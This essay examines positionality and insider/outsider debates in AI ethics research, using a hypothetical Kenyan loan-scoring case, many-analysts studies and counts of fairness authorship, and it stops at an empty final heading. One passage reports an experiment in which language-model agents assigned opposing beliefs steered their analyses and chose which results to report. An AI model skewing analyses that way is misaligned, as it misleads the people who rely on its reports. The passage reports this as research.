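# Positionality and epistemic humility in AI ethics research by outsiders to the communities studied

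## Researchers, communities and what it means to be outside

AI ethics research studies how people should build and use artificial intelligence systems, and what harm results when they do it badly. Computer scientists, philosophers, lawyers and social scientists all contribute, and much of their work concerns people whose language, country or way of life they do not share. This raises questions that anthropologists and sociologists have argued about for a century, about how far a researcher's background shapes the findings and how much an outsider can know about a community. AI researchers now discuss these questions using terms from those older fields, especially "positionality".

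In a hypothetical case, a team at a European university is writing fairness guidance for a loan-scoring app that savings groups in Kenya use. Nobody on the team has lived in Kenya. In each group, about two dozen neighbours pay a small sum into a common pot every week and can borrow from it. The app scores how likely each applicant is to repay, and its developers will use the guidance to judge when a score treats a member unfairly.

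### Where an author's choices enter

An ethical framework here means any product that specifies what counts as good or bad AI, such as a set of principles, a definition of fairness, a benchmark or a guideline.

Principles reflect the people who write them, even when they name values that hardly anyone opposes, such as privacy and fairness. Somebody has to pick the values, rank them for cases of conflict and decide whom they protect. Suppose the savings groups read every repayment aloud at the weekly meeting so that everyone knows where the money is. If the team writes that a member's repayment record is private, it opposes that practice, perhaps without knowing the practice exists.

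Definitions of fairness are often mathematical, which can make the choices behind them harder to see. Suppose 100 women and 100 men ask an app for loans, and 80 of the women and 60 of the men would repay. One common definition of fairness requires the app to approve the same share of women and men. Another requires it to approve the same share of the women and men who would repay. A perfect predictor would approve 80 women and 60 men, which meets the second definition but not the first. To meet the first by approving 70 of each, the app would have to refuse ten women who would have repaid and lend to ten men who would not. Mathematics does not settle which definition to prefer. Before applying either one, someone also has to decide to compare women with men, rather than newcomers with founding members or one family with another.

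Whoever builds a benchmark, a fixed set of items on which developers test systems, decides which items it includes and which answers are right. In *Mod-Guide*, Das, Alam and colleagues (2026) gathered 132 examples of online speech that members of two Bangladeshi minorities, Hindus and the Indigenous Chakma, found insensitive. They used the examples both to inform and to test a moderation tool that runs on the language model GPT-4. They defined "insensitive" speech as speech that is not openly hateful and that the majority tends to accept. They recruited participants partly through their own networks and earlier studies and partly through Facebook, and they put all the written material into Bengali, the national language. Each choice is defensible, but different choices could have produced a different test.

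Even in interview studies, where participants speak for themselves, researchers choose whom to interview. Dennison, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Designing Culturally Aligned AI Systems For Social Good in Non-Western Contexts*, studied eight AI projects in education, health care, farming and law. They considered only projects that were run by non-profit institutions, free to users and already in active use. They interviewed ten AI developers and seven practitioners who worked closely with field staff and users, but not the farmers and patients the projects served. From the transcripts and project documents, they built a scheme of 63 codes, which they used to develop 12 guidelines for designers. One of their main findings is that human labour mattered more than technical expertise in making the systems safe and effective. That may well be right, but the people who supply that labour are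 also best placed to notice its importance, and interviews with farmers might have led to a different emphasis.

### Positionality, reflexivity and the statement

Positionality is a researcher's social, linguistic, national and institutional position in relation to the people and subject under study, as it bears on the research. Because position is relative, a lecturer from Nairobi stands in one position towards a savings group in a coastal village and a very different one towards the European university that employs her.

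Reflexivity is the practice of examining, during research, how one's own position affects one's choices and interpretations. A positionality statement, which some fields call a reflexivity statement, is a passage in a paper in which authors say how their background shaped the work. Researchers can be reflexive for years without publishing a statement, or write one quickly before a deadline without having been reflexive during the research.

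The worry behind all three terms predates them. The anthropologist Narayan (1993), in *How Native Is a "Native" Anthropologist?*, traces it to the colonial setting in which anthropology took shape, when a Western observer described a foreign people and nobody asked about the observer's own position. Local people first entered the discipline as sources. Franz Boas, a founder of American anthropology, valued texts by trained "natives" because he thought they were authentic. When the Indian anthropologist M. N. Srinivas published a monograph on the Coorgs in 1952, A. R. Radcliffe-Brown vouched for him in the foreword as an Indian who understood Indian ways of thought. By 1970, Delmos Jones was accusing white anthropologists of having admitted such colleagues as tools for collecting data.

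Meanwhile, decolonisation had made the Western observer's position harder to ignore. In a 1964 article that Narayan quotes, Jacques Maquet argued that an anthropologist's view from a particular position is partial but not false, and that the error lies in taking the part for the whole. Feminist scholars then made a related point by insisting on the differences between women, and talk of "positioned" and partial knowledge became common in the 1980s. *Denaturalizing Ethnographic Epistemology* links the same decade to the debate over writers' power over the people they describe, known as "writing culture" after a 1986 volume by James Clifford and George Marcus.

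In *Thinking through the micro-politics of disclosure/exposure while researching race and gender*, Ménard, Lukate and colleagues (2026) write that pressure to provide positionality statements has grown over the past three decades and that many journals now require them. They also report that white researchers developed the method to study non-white people. A non-white researcher who uses it has to address suspicions of bias if she presents herself as an insider, and may still not seem neutral enough if she presents herself as an outsider.

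Computing researchers adopted this practice late, apparently through human-computer interaction, the branch of computing that studies how people use technology and that borrowed interviews and fieldwork from the social sciences. The papers by Dennison and colleagues and Das and colleagues, both from 2026 computing conferences, include positionality sections in their methods, and some conferences have begun to set rules for such sections.

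### Two doctrines about who can know

Most positionality statements rely on a distinction between insiders and outsiders that is less secure than it looks. In *Insiders and Outsiders*, the American sociologist Merton (1972) set out two rival doctrines about this distinction. He was writing during sharp racial conflict in the United States, and his main example was the call for a "black social science". He expected the same reasoning to appear wherever polarised groups became conscious of themselves, whether they were divided by sex, age, religion or nationality.

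According to the Insider doctrine, only members of a group can understand it. The doctrine holds that understanding a group takes a direct, intuitive feel for its life, which comes from growing up in the group or going through the experiences that make up that life. Non-members have done neither, and so have "a structurally imposed incapacity" to comprehend the group.

The Outsider doctrine reverses this. It goes back to the German sociologist Georg Simmel's essay on the stranger, and holds that only a non-member can give an objective account of a group. On this view, members absorb their group's customs and mistake them for truths, while a stranger has no such attachment and can look at conditions with less prejudice. The first doctrine would rule out the European team's research, whereas the second would consider the team ideally placed to do it because it knows so little about Kenya.

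Merton rejected both the Insider and Outsider doctrines because nobody has a single status. Each person holds a "status set" (woman, Kenyan, Methodist, treasurer, debtor), and different members of the set matter in different situations. If only Kenyans can understand Kenyan savings groups, then only women can understand the women in them, and a treasurer cannot understand a member who has fallen behind. Each status added this way leaves fewer people entitled to speak. The Outsider doctrine also fails, because a European with no stake in the village still has a stake in her discipline, her funding and her theory of fairness. Merton concluded that doctrines based on one status are unstable, and that social knowledge grows through exchange between insiders and outsiders.

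This refutes the claim that one status settles everything, but not the more modest claim that a particular status is a large advantage on a particular question. Several of the writers Mercer (2006) reviews in *The challenges of insider research in educational institutions* hold something like this modest view. They argue, for instance, that native anthropologists grasp the emotional side of behaviour more easily, or that minority scholars meet less distrust. Mercer pairs each advantage with a disadvantage. Insiders know the context but may never ask the obvious question. People may confide in a colleague, or may hold back because the colleague could judge them.

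Mercer's fieldwork shows how quickly a researcher can become more or less of an insider. She studied staff appraisal at two colleges in the Middle East while teaching at both. She thought fellow teachers usually saw her as more of an insider than managers did, but acquaintance mattered too. Interviews with two managers she was on good terms with felt quite different from one with a manager she had never spoken to. When one college made staff redundant, she felt more like an insider. At the other, she sometimes sensed the rapport change when she let slip that her student evaluations had been among the worst. She treats insider and outsider as the ends of a continuum with several dimensions, where a researcher's position depends on the time, the setting, the person being interviewed and even the topic.

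Participants can also treat a researcher as more of an insider than her knowledge warrants. Ménard and colleagues report such a case from interviews with Sierra Leonean migrant women about intimacy and relationships. Ménard, who conducted the interviews, had lived in Sierra Leone for a long time and spoke the language, so the women said things like "you know how African men are". She was close to an insider in language but not on the subject of the interviews, because she had never been married to a Sierra Leonean and knew little about marriage there. Since the conversations concerned marital violence, she did not interrupt, and she asked other Sierra Leonean women afterwards what the remarks had meant.

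### The outsider within and the "native" anthropologist

Collins (1986), in *Learning from the Outsider Within*, describes people who are insiders and outsiders at once. She begins with Black domestic workers in the United States, where almost 60 per cent of employed Black women did this work in 1940. These women cooked, cleaned and raised children in white households. They saw the families in a way that neither the families themselves nor the women's own husbands did, but they knew they would never belong. The sociologist Judith Rollins, who worked as a domestic for six months as research, once sat in an employer's kitchen writing field notes for ten minutes while the family talked as though she were not there.

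Collins argues that Black women in universities occupy a similar place, and that many of them have used it to see what their disciplines miss. She borrows Simmel's idea of the stranger, who is both near and remote and notices patterns that people more immersed in a situation overlook. Simmel's stranger need not have a history of subordination, but hers does. Her argument belongs with standpoint theory, the view that the position of marginalised people can, through collective critical work, yield better knowledge of some matters. She does not think the position is enough by itself, since class, region, age and sexual orientation divide Black women's experience, and the standpoint they share may be unclear to them until somebody articulates it.

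The European team could not acquire this sort of access by visiting, because hosts hide things from a guest that they forget to hide from a servant. Srinivas, who did fieldwork in a South Indian village in the 1940s, found that the villagers liked him but jointly kept from him the unpleasant incidents over sex, vendettas and money. The savings-group guidance is about money, one of the subjects those villagers concealed.

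Narayan uses the case of Srinivas, a supposed insider, to ask what the label "native" anthropologist is worth. Srinivas was Indian, and his family came from the same region as the village he studied, but he was also an Oxford-educated Brahman from the city. The village headman told him off for shaving after his ritual bath instead of before it. By his own account, he realised only in the village how far he and his family had moved from tradition.

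Narayan, who has a German-American mother and an Indian father, grew up in Bombay. Colleagues classed her as a native anthropologist of India, but her position was more complicated. In Nasik, her father's home town, the holy man whose storytelling she was studying pointed her out to elderly visitors as Ramji Mistri's granddaughter, which emphasized her local roots, while visits to a clever, poor barber made her ashamed of the chances her class had given her. In the Himalayan foothills, villagers introduced her as a local, as a woman from Bombay or, when they wanted some foreign glamour at a wedding, as a visitor from America. Narayan proposes dropping the fixed line between native and non-native and looking instead at shifting identifications and, above all, at the quality of a researcher's relations with the people she writes about. She asks whether a scholar from a poor American minority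 who studies her own community is really in the same position as a member of a Third World elite who trains abroad and comes home to study the less privileged. She also thinks foreigners who return to one place for decades deserve recognition as partial insiders, since they have gone through some of the experience that the Insider doctrine demands.

The European team would be wrong to conclude, from the fact that everyone is partly inside and partly outside, that it is no worse placed than anybody else. Identities can be many and shifting while some differences remain large and persistent, such as never having lived in a country. Narayan's argument counts against permanently fixing someone's position by a single label, but it does not imply that all positions are equally good for all purposes.

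### Hard cases of partial membership

An outsider is a researcher who is not a member of the community under study in a respect that matters to the research question. The term is less definite than everyday use suggests, because its meaning depends on the community, the respect and the question. Two recent AI papers show what happens when researchers try to specify all three.

Dennison and three colleagues, all of Indian origin, wrote the study; two work at a university in the United States and two at an industry research laboratory in India. Their origin makes them partial insiders to the seven projects that operated in India, four of them nowhere else, but not to the eighth, a text-message service for women in Ghana, Kenya and Nigeria. Even within India the label is coarse. The legal translation project alone covered ten languages, and "Indian origin" does not reveal how many of them the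 four can read. The label also omits their closest tie to the projects, which is that two of them helped to build three of the eight systems. On the question of whether those systems work well, these two are insiders whatever their nationality, with the knowledge and partiality that this brings. The team evidently saw this. The two builders were not interviewed, though their experience shaped the questions, and the author with the fewest professional ties to the participants conducted the interviews.

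In the study by Das and colleagues, caste, religion and ethnicity separate insiders from outsiders. Seven of the eight authors are ethnically Bengali and one is North Indian. Three of the Bengali authors are Hindu: the lead author comes from an underprivileged caste in Bangladesh, and the other two from a dominant caste in West Bengal. The other four come from Muslim communities. Most of the Hindu participants belonged to underprivileged castes, so the lead author is about as much an insider as a researcher can be on how low-caste Bangladeshis hear insults to Hindu worship. His two Hindu colleagues share the participants' ethnicity and religion, but not their caste or country. The colleagues from Muslim families share the participants' ethnicity, but by background belong to the religious majority whose remarks the participants were complaining about.

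None of the authors is Chakma. Being Bengali brought most of them closer to the Hindu participants, but it puts them in the dominant group relative to the Chakma participants, who supplied 79 of the 132 examples. When the team asked people how useful they found the tool's feedback, the answers varied by ethnicity and not by religion. With only 15 participants, this is thin evidence, but it suggests that the difference that mattered to users was ethnicity, where the authors had no Chakma insider.

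The same lead author held a third position in Das and Semaan (2026), *Decolonial Discourse in Postcolonial Contexts*, for which he interviewed 15 YouTubers in Bangladesh, India and Pakistan who make videos touching on Bengali identity and history. Nine were Muslim, and the Pakistanis did not speak Bengali as their mother tongue. One interviewee, a Bengali Hindu from India, said that hostile viewers regard Bengalis as "not Indian enough" and tell him to go to Bangladesh when he criticises the government. These viewers did not accept him as Indian even though his citizenship was not in doubt. Community membership depends partly on acceptance by others, who do not always agree. It also does not follow from being native to a country. *The Politics of Location* describes an Indian anthropologist working in India who was an outsider among mostly Western participants.

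Researchers therefore have to state, for each question, which of their attributes make them outsiders. The European team's statement that "None of us has lived in Kenya" is true and useful, but it leaves out what the team is badly placed to judge. The team can calculate whether the app's error rates differ between women and men, and living in Kenya would not change the result. Experience of the groups matters a great deal, however, in judging whether a member who pays late because of a funeral has defaulted. A male banker from Nairobi might be nearly as much of an outsider as the Europeans when judging whether wives take out loans that their husbands spend.

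A weakness of the scheme is that researchers fill in the blanks themselves and can choose the attributes that make them look good. They also may not know at the start which attributes will matter. Srinivas went to the village partly to understand his own roots, and found out there how much of an outsider he was. A team that lists its attributes before fieldwork will probably have to correct the list afterwards.

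## Whether a researcher's position affects what they can know

Listing how the European team differs from the savings groups is useful only if those differences affect what the team finds out. Writers who think they do may mean any of three things. The selection thesis, the weakest, is that a researcher's position influences which questions and categories she picks. The noticing thesis is that position also makes some facts easier or harder to notice. The advantage thesis, the strongest, is that marginalised positions can yield better knowledge of some matters than comfortable ones do. Someone can accept the selection thesis and reject the advantage thesis, so evidence for one is not necessarily evidence for the other.

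### Situated knowledge and the charge of relativism

The selection thesis and much of the noticing thesis follow from the idea of situated knowledge, which holds that all knowledge comes from some social position that affects what people notice and ask. The phrase comes from *Situated Knowledges* by the American feminist theorist Haraway (1988), who criticised what she called the "god trick", the pretence of "seeing everything from nowhere". She argued mostly from examples of sight. The pictures produced by an insect's compound eye, a spy satellite or a space probe near Jupiter depend on what the eye or instrument can register and how it processes the signal. The probe's pictures still contain facts about Jupiter, and a scientist who understands its camera knows which part of the truth they show. Haraway thought the same was true of human observers, and concluded that "only partial perspective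 promises objective vision".

Critics read this as relativism. If every account comes from a particular position, perhaps the team's account of the savings groups is true for the team, the treasurer's is true for the treasurer, and neither can correct the other. Haraway rejected that reading as firmly as she rejected the god trick. She called relativism "a way of being nowhere while claiming to be everywhere equally". Declaring all positions equal would require surveying them from outside, which she thought nobody could do.

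Haraway's argument is a good answer to the claim that all views are equally sound, but it gives no method for choosing between two partial views that conflict. If the team and the treasurer disagree about how many women received loans, they can count them. Counting will not settle whether it is fair to read out the names of late payers. For that kind of disagreement, Haraway recommends "power-sensitive conversation" among people who see different parts of the matter, but she doesn't say what to do if they still disagree afterwards.

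### Why a standpoint has to be achieved

Harding (1993), in *Rethinking Standpoint Epistemology*, traces the advantage thesis to Hegel's reflections on how the relation between master and slave looks from the slave's life. Marx, Engels and Lukács turned this into the "standpoint of the proletariat", and in the 1970s several feminist thinkers adapted the Marxist version to the relation between women and men. In one of the best-known statements of the feminist version, the political theorist Nancy Hartsock argued in 1983 that from some positions in society people cannot see how human relations really work, however well they mean.

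Harding illustrates this with the sociologist Dorothy Smith's argument that women do most of the work of caring for people's bodies and cleaning the places where they live, which frees men in the ruling groups for abstract work. The better women do this work, the more it seems to those men like a natural activity rather than work. A sociologist who never has to cook has little reason to ask why a society assigns cooking to one sex, but someone who starts from the cook's day immediately faces the question. Harding holds that such questions also lead to less distorted accounts of men's lives and of the whole social order, because people in dominant positions are the least likely to question beliefs that everyone accepts.

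Harding's position differs from Merton's Insider doctrine. She recommends marginalised lives as a starting point for everyone's research, including that of people who have never lived them. She adds that the answers often lie elsewhere, in what people at the centre believe and do when they make policy. In her view, starting from marginalised lives is necessary but not sufficient for the greatest objectivity.

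Standpoint theorists distinguish a position, which a person has already, from a standpoint, which people reach by working to understand what they see from that position. One reason is that experience shows effects more readily than causes. A woman whose loan application is refused may be unable to tell from the refusal whether the cause was her own record, a neighbour's or a rule somebody wrote in another country. People with little power may also have learned to describe their lives in the terms used by people with more power. Haraway says that seeing from below is "neither easily learned nor unproblematic", even for people who live there, and that it takes as much skill as the most advanced scientific imaging. She denies that people have direct access even to themselves, and the same doubt arises in arguments about whether authors can report their own biases. She also warns outsiders against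 romanticising the views of the less powerful, or claiming to see from positions they do not occupy.

Members of the same group can have different standpoints, so a researcher has to decide which to start from. The women in a savings group include a treasurer and a member who owes the pot money, and these two may want opposite things from a loan app. Haraway concedes that "there is no single feminist standpoint", and Harding insists on women's "many different lives". This protects the theory from the charge of treating all women as one, but it leaves the researcher with no rule for choosing among positions, and she may settle on the one whose complaints she already agrees with. A safer version ties the advantage of a position to the question being studied. Members who have been refused a loan are well placed to know what refusals do to a family, and treasurers to know when the cash runs short.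 This is more modest than Hartsock's claim about human relations in general, but a researcher can test it.

### From position to framework

None of this yet shows that position affects an ethical framework. The argument that it does needs four premises.

1. People who build an ethical framework have to make choices that neither logic nor data settles.
2. They choose among the options that occur to them, and favour those that seem normal.
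3. What occurs to people and seems normal to them depends partly on their position.
4. Colleagues who share a position tend to overlook the same options, so criticism among them does not reliably bring those options to light.

A framework built by people in similar social positions will probably have gaps that reflect those positions and that its builders will miss when they check their own work.

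The loan example supports the first premise, since a perfect predictor could satisfy one of its two definitions of fairness and fail the other. The second premise seems true of most people most of the time, although a team can make it less true by deliberately listing alternatives. The third is mainly the selection thesis, with a little of the noticing thesis. It needs the word "partly" because a statistician's training may shape what seems normal to her more than her nationality does.

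Defenders of ordinary scientific practice dispute the fourth premise. They argue that researchers already referee, replicate and criticize each other's work, so a biased choice should not survive for long. Many feminist biologists and social scientists reasoned similarly about sexist findings, which they blamed on bad science and thought could be corrected by applying existing methods more carefully. Harding calls this view "spontaneous feminist empiricism" and credits it with winning over scientists who would not have listened to a more radical complaint. But she thinks it explains only part of the problem. Although existing methods can catch an assumption that only some researchers make, they provide no systematic way to find one that the whole research community shares. In her account, many of the sexist assumptions became visible only because of the women's movement.

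Harding argues for "strong objectivity", in which researchers scrutinize their own social situation and shared assumptions as they already scrutinize evidence. In *Objectivity for Sciences from Below*, she starts this scrutiny from the experience of people whom research has traditionally excluded. She contrasts strong objectivity with the conventional "weak objectivity" of science that claims to be neutral about values, a standard she considers too lax.

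Harding's reply is convincing when the research community is uniform, but less so as the community becomes more varied. Through ordinary peer criticism, a referee who had grown up around savings groups might catch what three European referees missed. So whether the fourth premise holds depends on who writes and reviews fairness research.

Another objection is that the whole argument commits the genetic fallacy, the mistake of judging a belief by its origin. It would be a fallacy to conclude that this guidance is wrong because Europeans wrote it. The conclusion above is weaker. A framework's origin is a reason to check it for errors and gives some idea of where to look, but doesn't show that it contains any. Similarly, an auditor who learns that one man both kept and checked a firm's books has reason to examine those books first, even though she hasn't yet found a mistake.

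When researchers claim to have found all the main problems, who they are is itself evidence about whether the claim is true. Suppose the team writes that its guidance covers the main ways the app could treat a member unfairly. The only support for that claim is the team's own search, so who searched, and where, affects how credible it is. By contrast, anyone can check the claim that "the app approved 60 of the 100 men" against the records.

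### The savings groups in numbers

Suppose the European team tests the app on 100 men, who borrow on their own, and 100 women, who borrow in 20 groups of five whose members guarantee one another's debts. The app scores everyone individually and approves exactly those who would repay, 60 men and 60 women. It satisfies both definitions of fairness from the earlier example, and the team reports finding no unfairness between the sexes.

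The team does not know that a women's group receives its loan only when all five members are approved. The number of women who get money depends on how the 60 approvals are distributed across the groups.

| How the 60 approvals fall | Groups that receive a loan | Women who receive money |
|---|---|---|
| All five members pass in 12 groups, none in the other 8 | 12 | 60 |
| At random | 1 or 2 on average | about 7 on average |
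| Three members pass in each of the 20 groups | 0 | 0 |

In the random case, the chance that all five members of a given group pass is 60/100 × 59/99 × 58/98 × 57/97 × 56/96, or about 7 per cent. On average, 1.45 of the 20 groups are funded. Sixty men have their loans in every case.

The team's arithmetic is correct, and more data on individual scores would only have confirmed it. The oversight was counting applicants, when whether a woman got any money depended on her group. The team probably counted applicants because banks at home lend to individuals and textbook definitions of fairness compare individuals. This is an example of the selection thesis, and it led to an example of the noticing thesis, because a table with one row per applicant doesn't show that no women's group received a loan.

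An outsider could have learned all this by asking. "What happens after the app approves you?" would probably have been enough, and understanding the answer doesn't require having grown up in Kenya. The example therefore doesn't support the Insider doctrine. It gives qualified support to standpoint theory. Every woman in the groups knows the rule about the five, but she may not think it worth mentioning because everybody she deals with knows it too. She also cannot tell from her own refusal how the other 19 groups fared or how many men were approved. Harding's advice fits the case well because the question starts in the women's lives. To find the disparity, someone has to combine the borrowers' knowledge of the rule with the developers' records.

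The example does understate the outsider's difficulty, because people would readily tell a visitor the missing fact. Srinivas's villagers, by contrast, kept their money quarrels from him, and direct questions might not have helped. Even after learning the rule, the team would still have to decide whether to count women, groups or shillings, and whether the rule is unfair or is something the women value because it makes neighbours help each other to pay.

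### Same data, different answers

The savings case is invented. The best real evidence that open choices change results comes from many-analysts studies, in which organisers give many researchers the same data and question and compare their answers. *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (Bertran, Fogliato and Wu, 2026) summarises a well-known one from 2018, in which 29 teams tested whether football referees were more likely to give red cards to dark-skinned players. Twenty teams found significant evidence of bias and nine did not.

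To avoid choosing a question that invites disagreement, Aczel, Szaszi and Clelland (2026), in *Investigating the analytical robustness of the social and behavioural sciences*, sampled 100 published studies and had at least five analysts rework one claim from each. Of the 504 reanalyses, 74 per cent reached the original conclusion, 24 per cent found no effect or were inconclusive, and 2 per cent found the opposite. They matched the original effect size much less often. Only 34 per cent came close to it, and quadrupling the margin for "close" raised this to 57 per cent. The analysts had access to the original papers, which may have pulled some of them towards the published answer.

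So analysts' choices matter a good deal, even when the analysts are competent and have no evident reason to cheat. To support any of the three theses, though, a study has to show that it also matters who makes the choices, by linking results to something about the researchers. Aczel and colleagues saw no clear pattern by the analysts' self-rated statistical expertise.

The most prominent attempt uses an experiment by Breznau, Rinke and colleagues (2022), reported in *Observing many researchers using the same data and hypothesis*. They asked 161 researchers in 73 teams to test whether immigration reduces public support for social policies. The teams' estimates ranged from large negative effects to large positive ones. Part of the spread arose because the teams tested different hypotheses. Engzell (2023) objected in *A universe of uncertainty hiding in plain sight* that they could choose between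 two measures of immigration and among six areas of policy, such as pensions, housing and health care. Breznau and Rinke (2023) answered in *Reply to Engzell* that they had meant to imitate a common situation, in which researchers have a hypothesis and some data that look suitable for testing it. Engzell's objection is a reason to be less pessimistic about social science. It may even help the selection thesis, since deciding what "immigration" and "social policy" will mean is a choice of categories.

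Breznau and colleagues found that the researchers' characteristics did not explain the spread in estimates. Borjas and Breznau (2026), in *Ideological bias in the production of research findings*, reanalysed the data and disagreed. Before the analysis began, the organisers had asked participants whether immigration laws should be tougher or more relaxed. The new paper covers 158 researchers in 71 teams, who estimated 1,253 statistical models. Borjas and Breznau classed 31 teams as pro-immigration, nine as anti-immigration and the rest as moderate. After adjusting for discipline, team size and experience, they found that the pro-immigration teams' estimates were 0.085 higher than the anti-immigration teams', roughly the distance from the 16th to the 63rd percentile of all the estimates.

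The two men also propose that researchers' opinions affect their results through the design decisions they make. Combinations of five decisions, such as whether to count the foreign-born population or yearly arrivals, and whether to include every country, account for about two-thirds of the gap. The 2022 analysis held design decisions like these constant while testing for an effect of opinion, which would hide any effect that works through them. Similarly, a study of whether a diet causes weight loss would find nothing if it compared only people who ate the same number of calories.

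This association is not secure enough to be good evidence for the selection thesis. Without adjustment, the average estimate was 0.014 for pro-immigration teams and −0.019 for anti-immigration teams. The adjusted gap is much larger, mostly because of the adjustment for discipline. Auspurg and Brüderl (2026), in *Fragile Evidence for an Ideological Bias in the Production of Research Findings*, reproduced the published numbers and then argued that the way Borjas and Breznau coded disciplines had in effect removed four teams, with 80 estimates that contradicted the hypothesis. When they restored those teams, the effect was no longer statistically significant. According to the blog post *No evidence of ideological bias in immigration research*, which quotes their comment at length, they found no significant effect in 81 of 84 models. Borjas and Breznau had reported an effect in 88 per cent of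 their own 883 models, using a more lenient threshold.

Breznau and Borjas (2026) reply in *A Lack of Robustness in Robustness Checking from Auspurg and Brüderl* that nothing in the criticism warrants a correction. In the version issued by the Institute for Replication, Borjas and Breznau (2026) call the charge of a coding error "simply false". In the first version, they also suggest that Auspurg and Brüderl may themselves be biased, since the two have checked more than ten studies and found every one fragile. Using this to answer the point about the four teams is the genetic fallacy, because whether those teams dropped out of the estimate doesn't depend on the critics' bias. It is, however, a fair reason to examine how the critics picked their 84 models. The sample has only nine anti-immigration teams, so a few coding decisions can change the result, and the original paper describes its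 evidence as exploratory. It is therefore safest to treat the link between researchers' opinions and their estimates as unproven.

Even a solid correlation would not have established the cause, since nobody can randomly assign political opinions to researchers. Experimenters can, however, assign them to AI agents, which in this case are language models that write and run their own analyses. In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026) gave agents opposing beliefs on four questions, including the one about immigration, and told all of them to analyse the data rigorously. Each agent tried 100 statistical models over ten rounds and chose one to report. The two sides got nearly the same results in the first round, but the gap widened with each round and again when the agents chose what to report. In one pair, both agents found almost the same negative association between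 immigration and support for welfare. The agent with anti-immigration beliefs treated it as a finding, while the other suspected that differences between countries explained it and looked for a further adjustment. The opposing beliefs still produced a smaller gap when the experimenters scrambled the data so that there was nothing to find.

Miao and colleagues estimated that the agents' gap on immigration was 72 per cent of the human gap, but that comparison relies on the disputed data. Bertran and colleagues found a smaller effect. In nearly 5,000 runs, telling an agent beforehand that a hypothesis was plausible or implausible shifted its conclusions only modestly, whereas telling it to look for confirmation shifted them a lot. That team fixed in advance the quantity each agent was to estimate, but this cannot fully explain the difference, because Miao and colleagues still found gaps when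 they did the same. The agents in Miao and colleagues' study may have had more rounds in which to drift. An agent assigned a belief is only a rough stand-in for a person who has held one for thirty years. The experiments show that a prior belief can steer an analysis without anyone intending to cheat, but they do not establish how often this happens among people.

These results also bear on the premise about peer criticism. Human reviewers with doctoral-level training in statistics or related fields read summaries of 40 of the reports by Miao and colleagues' agents, and a majority of reviewers found no major error in 31 of them. The AI reviewer passed the two sides' reports at similar rates. Reviewers who see one respectable analysis cannot tell that the agent picked it from a hundred. In the human experiment, researchers rated each other's designs without seeing the results, and gave moderate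 teams higher scores than teams at either extreme. The reviewers may have been catching bias, or they may have been rewarding designs that looked familiar. Borjas and Breznau admit that the unusual designs could be nearer the truth.

City Journal, a conservative American magazine, published an account of the study which notes that half the participants wanted immigration laws relaxed and fewer than one in ten wanted them stricter. The account warns that a scientific consensus can itself be biased. Harding makes the same argument about science dominated by men.

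### How far this carries over to ethics

The opinions in these studies are a poor proxy for position, because people who share a language, a class and a country can still disagree completely about immigration law. The studies can show that something about a researcher other than her skill may influence her choices, but they offer little evidence on whether growing up in Nairobi would have led the European team to count groups instead of applicants.

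On the other hand, the analysts were given their question and data, so they had much less freedom than people writing an ethical framework. The European team chooses what to ask, whom to ask and what to count as harm before there are any data to analyse, so the third premise applies to more of its decisions. It would be reasonable to expect a wider spread of answers in ethics, though the many-analysts studies do not measure this.

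When two teams estimate the effect of immigration on the same outcome in the same countries and get opposite signs, at least one is wrong. But if two teams define fairness differently for the savings groups, one may have missed a fact, such as the rule about the five, or both may know all the facts and weigh privacy against trust differently. A better-placed observer could correct only the missed fact. A direct test would give teams from several countries the same app and the same fortnight with the same borrowers, and record which units they chose to count before anyone told them about the rule.

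## Country of work and the making of fairness frameworks

If researchers in similar positions overlook the same things, it matters how many of the people who define fairness work in the same few countries. Several teams have counted them by each author's listed institution, because papers rarely state nationality. Relying on institutions limits what the counts can prove.

### Who writes about fairness

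The broadest count is in *Whose fairness?* (2026) by Shrestha, Gautam and colleagues, most of whom work at a research centre in Nepal. They searched five databases of scientific papers for combinations of terms such as "bias", "artificial intelligence" and "decision-making". They added the proceedings of FAccT, a leading conference on fairness, accountability and transparency in AI, and followed citations to find papers the search had missed. They kept work published since 2015 that dealt explicitly with bias in AI, plus one influential paper from 2012, and sorted the resulting 692 publications by hand into five subjects. The largest, with 319 papers, is general fairness, which covers definitions of fairness and ways of reducing bias that are not tied to one application. The others are language models (151), health (115), recommender systems (69) and methods for data about networks (38).

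Of the 692 papers, 337 (48.7 per cent) have first authors at American institutions. China follows with 51, the United Kingdom with 47, Germany with 39 and India with 20. Among papers on general fairness, the American share rises to 58.3 per cent and the Chinese share falls to 1.3 per cent.

The Gini coefficient for first-authored papers is 0.78, where 0 means every country produces the same number and 1 means a single country produces them all. This covers only the 52 countries that produced any papers, and adding the roughly 140 with none would raise it to about 0.94. The measure ignores population, so some of the inequality arises because many countries are small, but population cannot explain why India has 20 papers and the United States has 337.

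Shrestha and colleagues also mapped which of the 2,502 authors had written together. American and British authors shared 29 papers, Americans and Canadians 17, and Americans and Germans 14. Chinese authors' international collaborations were mostly with Americans, on 13 papers. Authors in Africa, Latin America and South Asia hardly appear in the network. This makes peer criticism less likely to catch a shared oversight, because co-authors are the critics who see a study while its design can still change.

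The team worries most about the concentration in general fairness because it believes researchers in health and other applied areas take their definitions from that field. This is plausible, but less well supported than the counts. When software grouped the papers' abstracts by their wording, general fairness papers appeared in all four groups, which the team reads as a sign that their ideas spread. With the software's default settings, however, 90 per cent of them fell into one group. Similar wording would not prove borrowing anyway. Proving it would require recording which definition each health paper used and where it came from.

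The databases mainly cover English-language publications from richer countries, so the count partly measures who gets indexed. Shrestha and colleagues doubt that wider coverage would reverse the pattern. They also say their data do not directly show that concentrated authorship makes methods work worse elsewhere.

*NLP needs Diversity outside of 'Diversity'* (Tint, 2026) compares fairness researchers with their colleagues in natural language processing (NLP), the branch of AI that deals with human language. For each of 15 keywords, Tint took the 50 authors whom the search engine of the field's main archive ranked as most relevant. The fairness group was the 150 people found under "bias", "fairness" and "ethics", and the other 600 came from topics such as machine translation. North American institutions employed 48 per cent of the fairness group and 40 per cent of the others, while Asian institutions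 employed 10 and 27 per cent. Although the fairness group had a smaller share of people in Asia, it had a larger share of women, at 34 per cent compared with 18. The samples are small, and a search engine chose them. Even in random samples of this size, chance could easily explain the North American gap, but the Asian gap is too large for that.

### Affiliation and nationality

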